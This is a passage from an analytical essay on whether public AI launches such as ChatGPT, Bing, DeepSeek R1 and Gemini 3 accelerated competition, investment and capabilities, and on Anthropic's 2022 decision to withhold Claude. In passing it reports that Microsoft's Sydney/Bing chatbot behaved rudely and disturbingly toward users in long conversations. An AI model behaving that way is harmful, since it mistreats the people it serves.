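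Even by Gennai's account, Google's reviewers had no say over the launch. The reporting shows that Google wanted faster approvals, but not how many weeks of testing it cut or which tests it dropped. We also don't know whether the same two reviewers would have prevailed in a year with less competitive pressure, although Google's leadership had blocked Meena over similar concerns in 2020.

### Microsoft's earlier start

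Microsoft released its chatbot six weeks before Google, but it had started long before ChatGPT. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes how OpenAI shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022. After seeing it, chief executive Satya Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI. Microsoft's ethics staff had written about the dangers of a planned chatbot as early as spring 2022.

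Microsoft had been testing an earlier version of the chatbot, called Sydney, with users in India since late 2021. In November 2022, some of them reported rude behavior much like that of the version Microsoft released the following February, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*.

ChatGPT didn't cause Microsoft to build a chatbot, though it may have affected when and how the company launched its own. The strongest sign of its influence is a March 2023 email, seen by the *New York Times*, in which Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that its lead was sometimes only a matter of weeks. This belief makes close races most dangerous in the formal models.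 But Schillace wrote the email a month after the Bing launch, so it can't show why Microsoft chose that date.

OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down before the launch, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Microsoft went ahead, users had some disturbing conversations with the chatbot, and the company then limited the length of conversations. Critics quoted in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* suspected that more laboratory testing would have revealed that the chatbot's behaviour got worse in long conversations.

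That is reasonable evidence of a lack of care, but only some of it can be due to ChatGPT. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. It laid off the rest in mid-March 2023. Microsoft's responsible AI chief, Natasha Crampton, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

In January 2023, Microsoft invested about $10 billion more in OpenAI, the clearest example of funding increasing after ChatGPT's launch. But Microsoft already knew OpenAI's technology far better than most investors, so it had less to learn from ChatGPT about what the technology could do, though it did learn how many people wanted to use it.

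### Meta and the Chinese developers

Most of the evidence from Meta in the first two months after ChatGPT's launch is of people asking the company to move faster. Employees circulated internal memos urging it to speed up approval of AI products, according to one of six current and former Google and Meta employees interviewed by the *Washington Post*, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company always tried to keep its reviews efficient, but that its priority was making the right decisions. In February 2023 Meta set up a new product group for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and gave researchers access to its LLaMA language models. The new group is a plausible response to ChatGPT. The models are weaker evidence of one, because Meta must have started training them well before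 it could have reacted to the launch.

Several Chinese companies announced chatbots. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, said on 7 February 2023 that it was preparing one called Ernie Bot, and presented it on 16 March using recorded demonstrations. Its shares fell during the presentation. Baidu had been developing Ernie language models since 2019, so it too was turning existing research into a product. It opened Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August, after the Chinese government had introduced rules for such services and approved the first of them.

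An announcement can thus come months before a product, and in China the length of the delay depended heavily on the government. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, its analyst Hanna Dohmen thought at the time that some of the announcements were due to hype that would "likely cool down soon". Counting announcements would therefore exaggerate the size of the Chinese response. The announcements show that ChatGPT changed what companies wanted to be seen doing, and probably that it led Baidu to launch earlier, but we would need other evidence to show that it sped up research.

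### Why ChatGPT and not an earlier chatbot

None of these companies was reacting to a large jump in capability. ChatGPT ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and paying customers could already use closely related models through OpenAI's programming interface. For ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the model further to hold a conversation and put it on a free website. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in January 2023 that the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had.

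Google's own comparisons support this. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the children's fathers come in. ChatGPT said there were now five people in the room, while LaMDA correctly said seven because it counted the babies. But a Google employee noted with amazement that ChatGPT would pass the company's interview for an entry-level coding job, and the document had no corresponding result for LaMDA. These few examples don't establish which model was better, but they show that Google had a comparable system.

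Google therefore already knew that such a chatbot was possible. It learned from ChatGPT's launch that enormous numbers of people wanted one and would forgive its mistakes, at least if it came from a start-up. A Google employee told the *Washington Post* that people saw OpenAI as newer and more exciting, with "fewer sins to pay for". Timnit Gebru, who had helped to lead Google's AI ethics team until 2020, thought that Google had previously lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. Now it might see a threat to its main business, advertising, which Grant and Metz put at more than 80% of its revenue in 2021. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements.

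Two Meta releases in 2022 show that releasing a language model publicly isn't enough to set off this reaction. In August, Meta released BlenderBot, a chatbot. Meta defended it and left it online after it made racist comments, but few people were interested in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that it was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it would change the subject if a user mentioned religion. In November, Meta released Galactica, a model for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because critics found its output inaccurate and sometimes biased. There is no record of either release causing a "code red" at a rival.

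Character Technologies also let the public use its chatbots in 2022. Google knew well what Character's founders could build, but it still didn't rush to release LaMDA.

These cases weaken any general claim that public releases set off races. People remember ChatGPT because rivals reacted, so it is a poor guide to what the average release does. ChatGPT differed from BlenderBot mainly in how much the public liked it, which OpenAI had failed to predict. A developer that wants to avoid provoking rivals therefore can't be sure beforehand whether a release will do so.

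If LeCun was right, Meta's precautions made BlenderBot less popular, and companies may have concluded that caution would lose them users. A launch could in this way make the whole industry less careful, even if no rival launched sooner in response. But LeCun had an interest in this explanation, since it implied that Meta's technology was as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI had also spent about two years collecting users' judgements of its models' answers, which Riedl thought had given it a real advantage.

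The competition began before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI hurried to launch it partly because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot.

### DeepSeek's R1

By 2025 the industry knew that people wanted chatbots, and the large developers were already competing hard. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and that release is a test of whether a launch can still change rivals' behaviour. R1 was a *reasoning model*, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights, published a paper on how it had trained the model, and offered it free in an app. Within a week the app was the most popular free download in Apple's US App Store.

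On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models as cheaply as DeepSeek appeared to. If anything, they expected less investment in AI, but the large American technology companies kept to their plans to spend more on data centres.

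As with ChatGPT, the main reaction came some time after the technical news. In December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, and estimated that the final training run had cost less than $6 million. Investors could have read that figure a month before they sold their shares. A popular app and a week of press coverage seem to have prompted the selling.

On the day of the sell-off, Altman called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", without saying which. Chief executives rarely state so openly that a rival's launch has changed their schedule. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, but that launch was on schedule. Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would launch in about two weeks. His statement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI intended to launch some products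 earlier because of R1, but only weak evidence that it did.

R1 had more potential than ChatGPT to speed up research because DeepSeek released a working model and published much of its method. Within days, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, started a public project to reproduce R1's training. The release probably helped developers who were behind more than OpenAI, which had released its own first reasoning model in September 2024. This fits the expectation that publishing methods narrows the gap between competitors without necessarily improving the best models.

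President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the sell-off. Several states then banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, and members of Congress proposed a federal ban. The bans did nothing to speed up American developers, but Trump's words may have encouraged them to see themselves as part of a national contest. Two other decisions came too early to be responses to the sell-off. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on 20 January, and the next day he hosted the announcement of Stargate, an OpenAI data-centre project that the companies involved had been planning for some time.

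In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous capabilities, whereas testers had had six months with GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. A shorter test isn't always worse, but testers who have only days can't find something that takes two months to notice. We lack such direct evidence on testing time for Bard. However, the newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure in general, so we can't attribute the lost months to R1 or any other single launch.

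### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google and OpenAI reversed roles in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, its strongest model. Google made it available across its products, including Search, on the first day. Goldman reports that the model did well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. The Gemini app already had 650 million monthly users in October, but ChatGPT was still larger, with 800 million weekly users.

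About two weeks after the release, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He moved people and resources to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including OpenAI's advertising plans. He also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that week, on 11 December.

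GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo, but OpenAI can't have built it in response. The model was already good enough on 1 December for staff to compare it with Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters at the launch that the company had worked on it for many months. She said the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for releasing it that week. She had some reason to play down any hurry, and the memo is consistent with OpenAI having moved the release up by a few days or weeks.

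OpenAI changed its priorities in response to Gemini 3, and may have launched a finished model slightly earlier. This isn't evidence that it did less safety testing, because the memo covers products and resources, and the quick launch afterward doesn't show how long OpenAI had already been testing the model. It also isn't evidence of more investment, since OpenAI moved existing resources from one project to another. Delaying advertising also postponed revenue that could have paid for more research.

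OpenAI's reaction to a rival's launch in late 2025 was smaller than Google's reaction to ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT led Google to release a kind of product it had withheld for years, and to loosen the reviews that had delayed it. By late 2025, OpenAI was already releasing new models every few months, so a rival's launch could bring the next one forward by only a short time.

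## How much of the speed-up the launches caused

Investment in AI and the abilities of the best models have grown enormously since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but some of that growth would have happened without it. Investors had already been putting money into AI for most of a decade, so the growth after the launch may just continue an earlier trend. Around the same time, interest rates also rose, researchers found new ways to train models, and several developers had chatbots of their own nearly ready.

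To better estimate how much of the speed-up a launch caused, we can extend the trend from before the launch and measure how far the actual figures depart from it. We can also compare companies the launch should have affected with similar ones it shouldn't have, or look only at the few days around the launch, when other events have less time to affect the figures. Any change we attribute to the launch must follow it by a plausible lag, which is far shorter for share prices than for newly trained models.

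### Investment in AI companies

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has yearly figures on AI funding going back to 2013. Its private investment figures cover venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Its corporate total also includes acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

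| Year | Private investment in AI | Corporate investment in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145bn | $361bn |
| 2022 | $113bn | $253bn |
| 2023 | $104bn | $201bn |
| 2024 | $151bn | $253bn |
| 2025 | $345bn | $582bn |

Private investment in AI fell by about 8% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It only just passed its 2021 level in 2024, and the big jump came in 2025. ChatGPT's release date of late 2022 would be hard to guess from these totals alone.

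But investors were cutting back on start-ups of every kind in 2023, and AI companies did much better than the rest. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice of a shrinking startup funding* (2023) reported that AI companies had received one in four US venture dollars that year, more than double their share a year earlier. The change showed up within a few months in data from Carta, which manages share records for start-ups. In the first quarter of 2023, AI companies on its platform raised $754 million in Series A funding (usually a start-up's first large round), 58% more than in the previous quarter. Their share of all Series A funding rose from 10% to 27%, mostly because funding for other companies fell by 54%. If that funding had held steady, AI's share would have risen only to about 14%.

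ChatGPT therefore probably raised investment in AI in early 2023. A simple before-and-after comparison of yearly totals understates the effect here because of the general slump.

Generative AI companies, the group closest to ChatGPT, raised $170.9 billion in 2025, about half of all private AI investment. It's unclear how fast that figure grew. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) put the 2024 total at $33.9 billion, which would make 2025 a fivefold increase, but the 2026 edition gives growth of over 200%, so Stanford seems to have revised the 2024 total upwards. Either way, much of the money arrived more than two years after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. By then, investors had also seen AI companies earn large revenues and release a new kind of model, so we can't attribute all of the investment to the launch.

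The response also varied a lot by country, even though investors everywhere could see the same products. Private AI investment in 2025 grew by 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe. AI venture capital in EU member states had not risen back above its 2021 level, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). A popular launch seems to attract money mainly to places that already have companies able to spend it.

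Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, so the totals depend on a small number of decisions. Stanford counted 28 funding rounds of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. But Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that American venture capitalists shifted towards smaller and more frequent investments after ChatGPT's release, which helped people start more companies. Few of those companies can be training frontier models with so little money, so these investments probably did more to spread the use of AI than to speed up a race at the frontier.

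Companies can also react to a launch without investing anything. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares a group of Chinese firms with others in the same industries before and after ChatGPT. Relative to the comparison group, the firms talked more about AI and their real investment in it fell. The paper treats this as deliberate "AI washing", exaggerating their AI work to benefit from the public's interest. Counting mentions of AI in company reports would therefore overstate how much ChatGPT changed what companies did.

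### Data centres and computing power

The largest cloud companies spend even more than private investors do. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had capital spending of $251 billion in 2024 and over $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates from financial filings that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since March 2023 (*Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*). At that rate it would reach $770 billion in 2026, and as of June it was on track to do so, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

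Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were already increasing their spending quickly before ChatGPT. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, they spent a combined $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, growth of about 32% a year. The table extends that growth rate to 2026.

| Year | Spending if 2015–2020 growth had continued | Actual or planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $283bn | $251bn |
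| 2025 | $373bn | $416bn |
| 2026 | $491bn | about $720bn |

The planned figure for 2026 comes from Silicon Canals, which cites an estimate that about 75% of the large cloud companies' capital spending that year will go to AI infrastructure. For these four companies, that share would be about $540 billion, which implies total capital spending of about $720 billion.

In 2024, the four companies were still spending less than the old trend would have predicted. Their spending rose above the trend in 2025 and far above it in 2026. This comparison is rough because the older and newer figures come from different counts and Amazon's spending includes its retail business. Growth of 32% a year is also hard to sustain for a decade. If spending would have slowed without AI, AI accounts for more of the total than the table suggests.

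A general boom in business investment can't explain the rise, because other large companies' spending grew more slowly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect 52% by 2028, according to S&P Global (2026).

Some of this spending is clearly competitive. Pichai said that for Google the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If every company thinks that way, they will all build more than they would without rivals. But he could have made the same argument whether or not a rival had just launched something.

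Building more data centres also doesn't speed up research proportionally. Most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Customers' demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so developers may have to use much of their new capacity to serve customers.

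GPT-4, the biggest improvement the public saw in the year after ChatGPT came out, finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI. That was three months before ChatGPT's launch, so OpenAI had obtained the computing power for GPT-4 before then. The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but we don't have a matching figure for earlier years, so we can't tell whether growth has sped up.

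Money also takes time to become computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shortages of memory and advanced packaging (which joins chips and memory into one unit) limited AI chip production in 2025. During such shortages, extra money may mostly raise prices and lengthen queues.

### What happened to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The scores below, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, show how leading models improved.

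| Model | Developer | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The best score rose by less than one point in the year after GPT-4's release. The real change could have been larger, because the uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone runs from 114.6 to 132.7. But there is no sign that capability grew faster in 2023, when Google and others were rushing to release products.

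In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The faster growth therefore began about 17 months after ChatGPT's launch. The two main explanations are that investment following the launch started to produce better models around then, and that developers found a better method.

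The dates fit reasonably well with the time it takes to turn investment into new models. Microsoft put about $10 billion more into OpenAI in January 2023. OpenAI then had to obtain computers and train and test models, and it released GPT-4 seven months after training ended. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch dates to May and June 2024, scored 132.3 and 130.0, both clearly higher than GPT-4. Neither was a reasoning model of the kind that DeepSeek's R1 later made famous.

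Reasoning models probably explain more of the change, though. Epoch AI finds that since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If money alone had sped up progress, we would expect models without reasoning to have improved faster than before as well. The comparison is imperfect because developers moved their effort to reasoning models once they saw how well they worked. The explanations also overlap, since teaching a model to reason takes a lot of computing power, and investors excited by ChatGPT may have paid for some of it.

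The date of the change is also imprecise. Epoch AI's method dates the change in trend to a single month, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual. Strong models released late in the period can therefore shift the estimated date.

It's also debatable what "almost twice as fast" means on this index. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. But other measures do show an acceleration. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models released since 2019 can complete. That length began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it tested.

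In 2026, AI systems that help with AI research may have become another cause of the speed-up. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. A developer can get this kind of speed-up from a model it never releases.

### How markets reacted to launches

Share prices move quickly, so they give a cleaner test of whether a launch itself changed anything. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) used an event study, which compares returns around a single event. They used a language model to classify 19,265 tasks from 923 occupations by whether ChatGPT could help people do them more effectively. They then combined these results with data on the jobs at each listed American company to measure how exposed its workforce was to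 generative AI.

They then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure. In the two weeks from 30 November 2022, shares in the most exposed group returned 0.44 percentage points more per day than those in the least exposed group, or almost 5% in total. There was no obvious difference in the weeks before the launch and no reversal afterwards. The result also held within industries and when the researchers left out technology companies. Over the first four months the gap was 9%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *They’re Calling It the AI Bull Market*.

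This is good evidence that investors learned something from the launch, even though OpenAI was already selling access to similar models. But they mainly learned which companies might save on labour. An insurer's share price can rise because a chatbot might do some of its paperwork, without giving any AI developer more money or computers. The study also measures only the difference between groups of companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded. We can't determine from it whether research sped up.

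*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major releases by four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. It found that long-term US government bond yields fell around the release dates and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mostly around releases that were good news about the rate of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Investors seem to have used these releases to update their expectations of how fast AI was advancing. They could have done so even if the releases had no effect on the speed of AI progress.

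Company spending is closer to what we want to know. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured companies' exposure to AI in late September 2025, then tracked their spending over three quarters. A company one standard deviation more exposed than another spent about 9.6% more on buildings and equipment, after allowing for its spending the year before. But the exposed companies may have been the ones with the most reason to build data centres, regardless of that autumn's releases.

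*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate how active language-model researchers were after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Activity fell in the week of the release and then picked up. But OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, which makes LLaMA's longer-term effect hard to separate. The paper warns against strong causal claims and aims only to show that open releases can stimulate research.

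### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict these effects before releasing GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, describes the attempt and gives the risk of acceleration as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch.

OpenAI recruited forecasters and judged their expertise by their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the model's release date, publicity and commercialisation, among other things, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, an earlier model.

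OpenAI had learned from recent releases that keeping publicity quiet may not help much, especially when a release makes new capabilities easy to use. It didn't name ChatGPT, but the description fits ChatGPT's launch well.

In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was most likely to have an effect by raising demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, knowledge that scientists pass to each other in person and existing export-control agreements. Baidu presented its chatbot two days after GPT-4 came out, but it had announced the plan five weeks earlier, so the timing doesn't test the prediction about demand abroad.

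OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a forecast that counted against its own release date. But it gave no effect sizes and didn't say which indicators it used or how many forecasters took part. The missing effect sizes matter because almost any delay to a launch will also delay some of the responses to it. The published prediction would be the same whether the forecasters expected a six-month wait to slow rivals by a week or by five months. OpenAI called its approach experimental.

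### An estimate

The figures in the rest of this section are judgements, because none of the studies measures how much sooner developments came as a result of a launch.

If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the public would probably have got a similar chatbot within two to six months. Anthropic had already trained Claude, Microsoft was testing its own chatbot, and OpenAI had earlier planned to launch an assistant in March 2023. Google wasn't far behind. Its unreleased PaLM model scores 114.6 on Epoch's index, four points below GPT-3.5. That gap equals about six months of progress at the pace of the time, though the uncertainty in both scores is much larger than the gap. The launch therefore probably led rivals to release their chatbots two to six months earlier.

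The rise in investment that followed ChatGPT would also have started later, when some other chatbot became popular. That could have taken longer than six months, because nobody knew beforehand which chatbot people would like, and Meta's BlenderBot had attracted little interest. A reasonable range for the delay is two to nine months.

The effect on capability is smaller, because investment accounts for only part of the faster progress since 2024. Suppose that ChatGPT brought investment forward by *m* months, and that the investment explains a share *s* of the extra 7 points a year on Epoch's index. Without the launch, the best models would have scored 7*sm*/12 points lower, a gap that takes 7*sm*/15 months to close at 15 points a year. The launch therefore brought capability forward by about one month if *m* = 4 and *s* = ½, and by nearly three months if *m* = 9 and *s* = ⅔. A range of zero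 to three months seems right for models released by the end of 2025. The effect could be as much as six months if ChatGPT's success was lucky and no other developer would have matched it for a year.

GPT-4 is a different case because no rival was close. Among the models Epoch scored, none from another developer matched it until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. Delaying GPT-4 by six months would have kept that level of capability from the public for most of those six months. It might also have slowed rivals, who would have had less evidence that such a model was possible. But they needed nearly a year to catch up even with GPT-4 available to study, so a delay would probably have set them back three months at most.

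The public launches together had a larger effect than any one of them. If they caused between a quarter and two-thirds of the extra progress since April 2024, the best models reached their December 2025 capability about three to nine months earlier than they would have if every developer had kept its models private. If they caused all of it, the best models reached that level about 17 months earlier. Even 17 months may be too low, because developers might not have been able to keep up the older pace of 8 points a year without paying customers.

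## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

If a launch leads rivals to release their products months earlier, a developer that is ahead could try to avoid speeding them up by not launching. Anthropic took this approach with Claude in 2022. The Claude case is a better test than the GPT-2 case of whether one company can delay a commercial race by holding back.

### When Claude was ready

Accounts of when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude differ by a few months. Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), dates the training to spring 2022. Perrigo, who interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees two years later, writes that Anthropic had just finished training Claude that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out, which points to late August. Both could be right, because developers train chatbots in stages. Anthropic may have had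 a usable version in spring and a much better one by the end of the summer.

Some people outside Anthropic could use Claude before the company released it to the public. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, has described a version that friends of the company talked to through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Anthropic released Claude publicly in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. It had therefore held Claude back for six months to a year, depending on the date used for the end of training. Holding it back could have delayed a race only until 30 November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT started one.

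### The reasons Anthropic gave

*Core views* discusses the withheld model in two sentences of a passage about capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic mostly didn't publish such research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without publishing them. It decided to use Claude for safety research first, and began releasing the model once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

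Anthropic doesn't mention a race in this passage, but it warns elsewhere in the same document that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI they can't trust. When Amodei spoke to Perrigo in 2024, he put concern about a race first among his reasons for holding Claude back. He suspected he had been right to wait, but added that "it's not totally clear-cut".

Amodei gave a fuller account on an Indian podcast in February 2026, which NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. Once another company released a chatbot, the race had begun, and Anthropic felt free to release its own. Amodei thought the world had probably "gained a few months". He also called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because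 of it.

These explanations are compatible, since a company that is careful about showing what its model can do is presumably worried about how others will react. But the emphasis moved from what Anthropic wanted to do with the model to what its rivals would have done, and all the explanations date from after ChatGPT became a sensation. If Amodei feared a race in the summer of 2022, before anyone knew how popular a chatbot could be, he was probably worried that Claude's abilities would impress other developers, not that it would attract a hundred million consumers. A company of about 50 people may also have had practical reasons to wait, though Anthropic hasn't given any.

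### The delay as a costly signal

Anyone can claim to care about safety, so a claim alone tells outsiders little. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner look for something more convincing. They wrote it for CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and most of it concerns governments. Its subject is the *costly signal*, a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down or breaks its word. A sender that doesn't mean what it says will usually be unwilling to risk that price, which is why others can believe the signal. The paper takes four kinds from earlier scholarship:

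| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Up front, but it can earn the money back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

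Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue that they believed it couldn't recover later. By waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage. They thought Anthropic aimed to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to eventually win more customers.

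Anthropic certainly lost something by holding Claude back, but it is less clear whether it knew how much. Perrigo puts the likely cost at billions of dollars, an estimate made in hindsight that depends on how popular ChatGPT turned out to be. If Amodei expected Claude to attract a modest number of users, he thought he was giving up a modest amount, and the decision is weaker evidence of his commitment. Against this, Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but the source for that is presumably Amodei.

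Anthropic may also have earned some of the money back. Many people who worked on AI safety saw the delay as proof that the company put safety ahead of money, and they gave Amodei's warnings about the technology more credit than Altman's. That reputation helps with recruiting, governments and cautious business customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder who ran Anthropic's policy work, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that safer technology would make more money. If the bet is right, the delay belongs partly under reducible costs, and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

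Anthropic didn't announce in 2022 that it had a chatbot and was holding it back, so its rivals couldn't take the delay as a sign of restraint at the time. Anthropic described the delay only in March 2023, when the disclosure could still influence regulators, recruits and investors but was too late to affect the timing of ChatGPT.

Anthropic held Claude back quietly, which makes it less plausible that the decision was a bid for publicity. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a pattern he sees going back seven years, in which developers scare people about a model, enjoy the media interest and then release it. GPT-2 fits that pattern better than the first Claude does, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a lot of publicity. Two of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Amodei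 led the team that built the model, while Clark's policy team devised its staged release, which Clark defended in public. They didn't seek publicity for withholding Claude, even though they had seen how much attention a withheld model could get.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask about any signal of good intentions, including how easily a developer could fake it and how its meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. Anthropic couldn't easily have faked having Claude, because it released the model some months later and people could see that it was good. But observers now reward companies for withholding models, so the next withheld model will be weaker evidence of its developer's motives than Claude was.

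### Toner and Altman

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the think-tank paper came out in October 2023, so a few paragraphs criticising the hype around ChatGPT and praising a competitor caused a lot of trouble. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a *New Yorker* account, based on an unnamed source, in which Altman confronted Toner and then spoke to board members one by one about replacing her. When the members compared their conversations, they found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly described his approach as ham-fisted but not manipulative, and saw the episode as a normal, healthy boardroom debate.

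OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the company's staff, and Toner lost her board seat. The paper was one of several sources of tension, so Altman's firing can't be attributed to the Claude delay alone.

The episode tested a different costly signal. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios that Altman had often pointed to the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to trust OpenAI. The board used that power but couldn't keep him out. Murdick thought that people who wanted to release products quickly and profitably now had the advantage. He said it was too early to judge the company signals the paper had discussed, including Anthropic's.

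### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

In praising Anthropic's restraint, *Decoding Intentions* assumes that it helped to avoid a race, or at least didn't contribute to one. Reporting on OpenAI complicates that assumption.

Kevin Roose described the rush to launch ChatGPT in a *New York Times* column of 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* In mid-November 2022, an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks. Some were confused, because they had spent the year preparing to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Some of OpenAI's leaders worried that rivals would upstage GPT-4 by releasing their own chatbots first. They also thought that releasing a chatbot based on an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new one. Roose's sources were people with knowledge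 of the company, three of whom described the original plan. He didn't name the rivals.

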